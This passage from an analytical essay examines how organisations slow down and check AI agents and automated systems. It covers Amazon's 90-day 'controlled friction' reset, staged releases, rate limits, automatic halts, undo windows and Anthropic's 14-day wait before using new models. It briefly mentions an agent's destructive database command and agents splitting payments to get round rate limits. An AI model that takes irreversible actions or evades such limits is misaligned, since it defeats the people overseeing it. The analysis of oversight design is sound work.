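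Such barriers work differently from laws. A driver can break a speed limit and risk a fine, but cannot go faster than 100 miles an hour in a car built not to exceed that speed. Difficulty and expense usually prevent an activity too, so they are strong barriers while they last, but a new technology can suddenly remove them. Court files lost their old protection once courts put them online in searchable form, although no legislature had voted to remove it.

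Surden advises policymakers to look for these protections before the technology spreads and to decide which ones to replace with rules. A rule can be more precise than the barrier it replaces. Paper files obstructed historians as much as thieves, but a court can black out the account numbers and put everything else online. Similarly, the benefit office could replace its weekly payment run, which makes every claimant wait, with a three-day hold on payments to newly changed bank accounts. That might stop much of the same fraud while delaying very few people.

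Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, propose a more general rule. They divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. A red-light camera can automate all three by photographing a car, looking up its owner and posting a fine. They argue that anyone who automates one stage should deliberately preserve a proportionate amount of inefficiency in another, usually by keeping people who can use their judgement. One reason is that lawmakers tend to assume some leniency. If the police catch one in a hundred drivers who run a red light, a $200 fine costs drivers an average of $2 per offence. A camera at every junction raises that to $200 without any change in the law.

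Where the inefficiency goes matters a great deal. Robodebt had plenty in its appeals process, which slowed down the people the scheme had wronged. Hartzog and colleagues have human judgement in mind, not just any delay, but a person who has to check the output of a very fast stage may have no time to judge. They describe a security robot that can scan 1,500 number plates a minute. If it flagged one plate in a thousand, an officer would have 40 seconds to check each flagged plate.

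Some engineers have built slowness into systems on purpose. In *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), the legal scholar Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle discuss the stock exchange IEX, which sends orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. The cable delays orders by 350 microseconds. No ordinary investor would notice this delay, but it stops the fastest traders from exploiting prices that the exchange has not yet updated.

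Password systems use delay in a similar way. If checking a password takes a tenth of a second, someone who logs in once hardly notices, but a thief who tries a billion passwords needs more than three years. A thief with a thousand machines working in parallel needs only 28 hours. An organisation that wants to slow agents down therefore has to limit what they do in total, because slowing each agent achieves little if somebody can start a thousand copies.

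### Amazon's 90-day reset

Amazon added friction on a large scale in March 2026, after a series of failures on its retail website. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. On 5 March a six-hour outage stopped them from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. NDTV, summarising a Business Insider report on internal documents, reports 120,000 lost orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

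Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president responsible for the infrastructure of Amazon's site, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. For 90 days, an engineer who wanted to change any of about 335 critical systems had to get two people to review the work, record the change in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that enforced Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called these practices temporary and promised more durable safeguards, some using fixed rules and others using AI agents.

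A second reviewer may help less than expected, because both reviewers may well miss the same faults. Neither can stop a change that never reaches them. According to the internal documents, the 5 March outage followed a change that somebody released without formal documentation and approval. That outage accounted for 98 per cent of the orders reportedly lost on the two days. Amazon already had a check that might have prevented most of the harm, but people could bypass it. Making the approval tool compulsory would probably help more than adding a second reviewer, provided that Amazon's systems block any change the tool has not approved.

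AI's role in the incidents is disputed. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that a briefing for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the line before the meeting. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the same newspaper, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for any AI-assisted change.

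Amazon replied in a public correction that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, and told Fortune (2026) that junior staff did not need senior approval for such changes.

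These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The reset applied to certain systems whether a person or an AI wrote the change, so Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI. Amazon's count covers only the outages discussed at one meeting, whereas the deleted line described a pattern over several months. Its claim that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, since the engineer acted on an AI tool's advice. However, an engineer who read the old wiki directly might have made the same mistake. AI may also have contributed indirectly by giving reviewers more changes to check. Still, there is little public evidence that AI-written code caused the March outages.

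The added reviews also needed people to do them. Amazon had made peer review compulsory for access to live systems after an earlier incident at AWS, its cloud computing business. The newsletter Last Week in AWS objected that this required the kind of staff Amazon had been laying off. The company had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, although many of those who left in the first round were middle managers and may never have reviewed code. The objection is serious, because a rule that doubles the number of reviews can easily overload the remaining reviewers.

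### After the 90 days

The reset should have ended around the second week of June. Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether the reset reduced outages or whether any of its rules became permanent. Fewer outages that spring would be weak evidence that the reset worked, because an exceptionally bad week is likely to be followed by better ones whatever the company does.

People elsewhere in Amazon have since argued against relying on human approval. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said in June that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well but soon do a poor job. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) describes his alternative, which he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, the logs record whom it acted for, and that person remains responsible for what it does.

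In Surden's terms, narrow permissions prevent harm, whereas personal responsibility works like a speed limit. Responsibility may make engineers more careful about what they hand to an agent, but it cannot stop an agent that has already begun to delete something. Brandwine reports that explaining to an agent why an action would cause an outage works better than just forbidding the action. Such explanations may well reduce mistakes, but they rely on the agent to follow what it reads. Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest here, because it sells services for running agents and customers would gain much less from them if a person had to approve every action.

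Amazon has also continued to push for speed. In October Terkowitz published a memo urging all its software engineers to use AI in their daily work (*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, 2026). In November Bishop reported that an AWS team had taken an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week (*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, 2026). Later that month the head of AWS said that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and called on companies to be bold (Moore, *Get the foundation right*, 2026). None of this shows what happened to the 335 retail systems, because a company can sensibly release a new product in a week and still take its time over changes to the checkout page.

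### Releasing a change to one case in a hundred

An organisation can slow a change without slowing all the work by using a staged release, in which it tries the change on a small share of cases before extending it. This guards against a single instruction or model getting every case wrong at once.

Suppose an agency's AI agents decide 10,000 claims each working day. The agency tries a new rule on 100 randomly chosen claims, and staff read all 100 decisions before the agency applies the rule to any others. The table shows the first day's results if the rule is faulty.

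| Share of claims the fault affects | Wrong decisions, full release | Wrong decisions, 1% release | Chance that the 100 claims include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |

If staff recognise a wrong decision when they see it, the trial almost always reveals the most common fault and usually misses the rarest. A second day with 1,000 claims would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one case of the rarest fault. Staff can run the old version on the same claims and read only those on which the two versions disagree.

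The trial delays good rules by a day. If a good rule would correct 5 per cent of decisions, that delay leaves 495 claims wrong. If a bad rule makes 5 per cent of decisions wrong and the agency withdraws it after six weeks, it produces 15,000 wrong decisions without the trial and fewer than 100 on average with it. The trial therefore reduces errors overall if more than about 3 per cent of new rules are bad. Slow retraining of clerks, with the same six weeks to withdraw a bad rule, helped only if about two-thirds were bad. The trial does much better because it lasts only a day and somebody examines the results before the agency applies the rule more widely.

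Some faults will pass any trial of this kind. A one-day trial is too short to catch a fault whose first sign is a complaint three weeks later. Other faults appear only at full scale. Suppose a new model makes agents likely to copy a bad practice, so that each agent would pass it to ten others if they all ran that model. If only one agent in a hundred runs it, and the others don't copy the practice, each case leads to only 0.1 more on average. The practice dies out during the trial, then spreads once every agent has the new model. A staged release also protects only against changes that go through it. At Cloudflare, engineers changed the database gradually, but every faulty file went to the whole network.

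### Limits, halts and time to undo

A rate limit caps the number of actions that agents can take in a day, so a fault does less harm while people work out what is wrong. A low fixed cap would give up much of the benefit of automation. An organisation could instead require a person to read a sample of recent cases before approving each doubling of the pace. Robodebt's 52-fold increase in pace would have needed six such approvals. Senior officials might have given all six, but somebody would have had to look at debts calculated from averaged income each time. Rate limits do not prevent a single destructive act, and agents may get round a limit on the size of payments by splitting a large one into several small ones.

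An automatic halt lets work run at full speed until some measurement crosses a threshold. If the agency normally refuses 5 per cent of claims, it could stop the agents whenever they refuse more than 50 out of 500. Chance alone would almost never produce that many refusals, and if a fault tripled the refusal rate, the agents would probably stop within 500 claims, long before most complaints arrived. But a fault that underpaid everyone by £10 would not change the refusal rate, so the agents would carry on. False alarms also do harm, because they delay money that people need.

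American stock exchanges introduced automatic market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and usually for another 15 if it falls 13 per cent. At 20 per cent the market closes for the day. In March 2020 the index reached the first threshold on four days, stopping trading each time, but did not reach the second on any of them. The halts may have calmed sellers, but nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them.

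China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. On 7 January share prices fell by 5 per cent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within about two minutes of the restart the fall had reached 7 per cent, which closed the market for the day. Because the thresholds were so close together, traders had good reason to sell before a second halt prevented them from doing so. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

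Halts can also cause trouble when markets depend on one another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in fewer than 500 individual shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so halts in some securities made others harder to value. An agency that stops one group of AI agents needs to know which other agents rely on their output.

A short halt can be useful. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes, trading in one futures market paused automatically for five seconds, and prices there began to recover just afterwards. Five seconds was enough for other trading programs to respond. But if staff have to read files to find a fault, the halt has to last until they finish.

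A period in which people can undo an action helps with mistakes they notice soon afterwards. Railway's 48-hour window would have protected PocketOS's database if it had covered the command the agent used. But nothing is final until the window closes, and a claimant whose payment is on hold may miss a rent payment. Organisations can limit this harm by delaying only suspicious actions. Since October 2024, for example, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

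It makes sense to require a person's approval before an agent takes an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions among its own customers are irreversible. At that rate, a reviewer who can manage ten careful reviews a day could cover the irreversible ones among 1,250 actions. The organisation should identify irreversible actions by the type of command rather than by the agent's own description. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customer experience. At a retailer, that could include almost every change, and the reviewers would soon have too much to read.

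### Whether the checks survive competition

A company may drop a valuable check because other people would suffer most of the harm. Suppose a check costs $1 million a year and prevents an accident that has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and would cause $200 million of damage. The check prevents an average of $4 million of damage a year. If the company would pay for only a tenth of that damage, the check saves it only $400,000 a year, so it makes more money without the check. Amazon acted within days when it was losing its own orders, while the Australian government, whose errors harmed benefit recipients, took almost three years to stop Robodebt.

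Companies also see the drawbacks of a check sooner than its benefits. The consultancy Bain tells technology leaders that most of what slows organisations down is coordination that humans needed, and that AI makes this coordination irrelevant. It recommends setting up small teams that work with agents, protecting these teams from existing processes, and comparing their speed with that of the rest of the company. Bain still wants people to check the agents' work and answer for it.

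But the comparison it suggests lasts only 30 to 60 days and covers two or three projects. Suppose a team without the old processes causes a serious failure once every two years on average. If three such teams work for 60 days, there is a 78 per cent chance that none of them causes a serious failure, in which case the company sees only the gain in speed. The memo that Terkowitz published acknowledges a similar problem at Amazon. Long-term results are slow to appear and hard to measure, so Amazon has sometimes counted code changes or use of AI tools instead, although the memo calls these measures deeply flawed.

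Companies seem to have become more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July, 75 per cent of respondents whose organisations deployed autonomous agents said that they already allowed some changes to live systems without human review or were working towards this within a year. In August, the figure was 56 per cent. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

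A fall of 19 points in one month probably exaggerates any real change. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents, so the 56 per cent would have a margin of error of about nine points even with a random sample. The sample was not random, because VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose whether to take part, and each month's survey used a separate group. The share using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent between the surveys. Companies are unlikely to have changed tools that quickly, which suggests the two groups differed. Plumb did find a similar fall, from 88 to 61 per cent, among people with the final say over buying AI, so a larger share of them in August does not explain the result.

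Respondents had good reason to be cautious. Of those whose organisations tested AI systems before release, 61 per cent said at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. Yet 30 per cent of respondents in August and 31 per cent in July expected human review to be their fastest-growing reliability expense. Companies may therefore be keeping human approval without paying for the extra reviewing it needs.

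Checks are more likely to last if competitors have to adopt them too. An American stock exchange cannot attract traders by dropping the market-wide circuit breaker, because the rule applies to every exchange. IEX shows that a voluntary delay can survive when some customers want it, but IEX handles only a small share of American trading.

AI companies face the same pressure when they use new models in their own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. The wait gives staff a chance to find faults before the model helps build its successor. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the company loses only two weeks of the new model's advantage.

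A two-week wait may not be long enough, given that OpenAI took more than five weeks to recognise the significance of its agents' message boards. A fixed wait helps only if people use it to study the model and can extend it when they find something worrying. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment. A competitor that doesn't adopt it can put each new model to work two weeks sooner. Amodei has also proposed legislation that might require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
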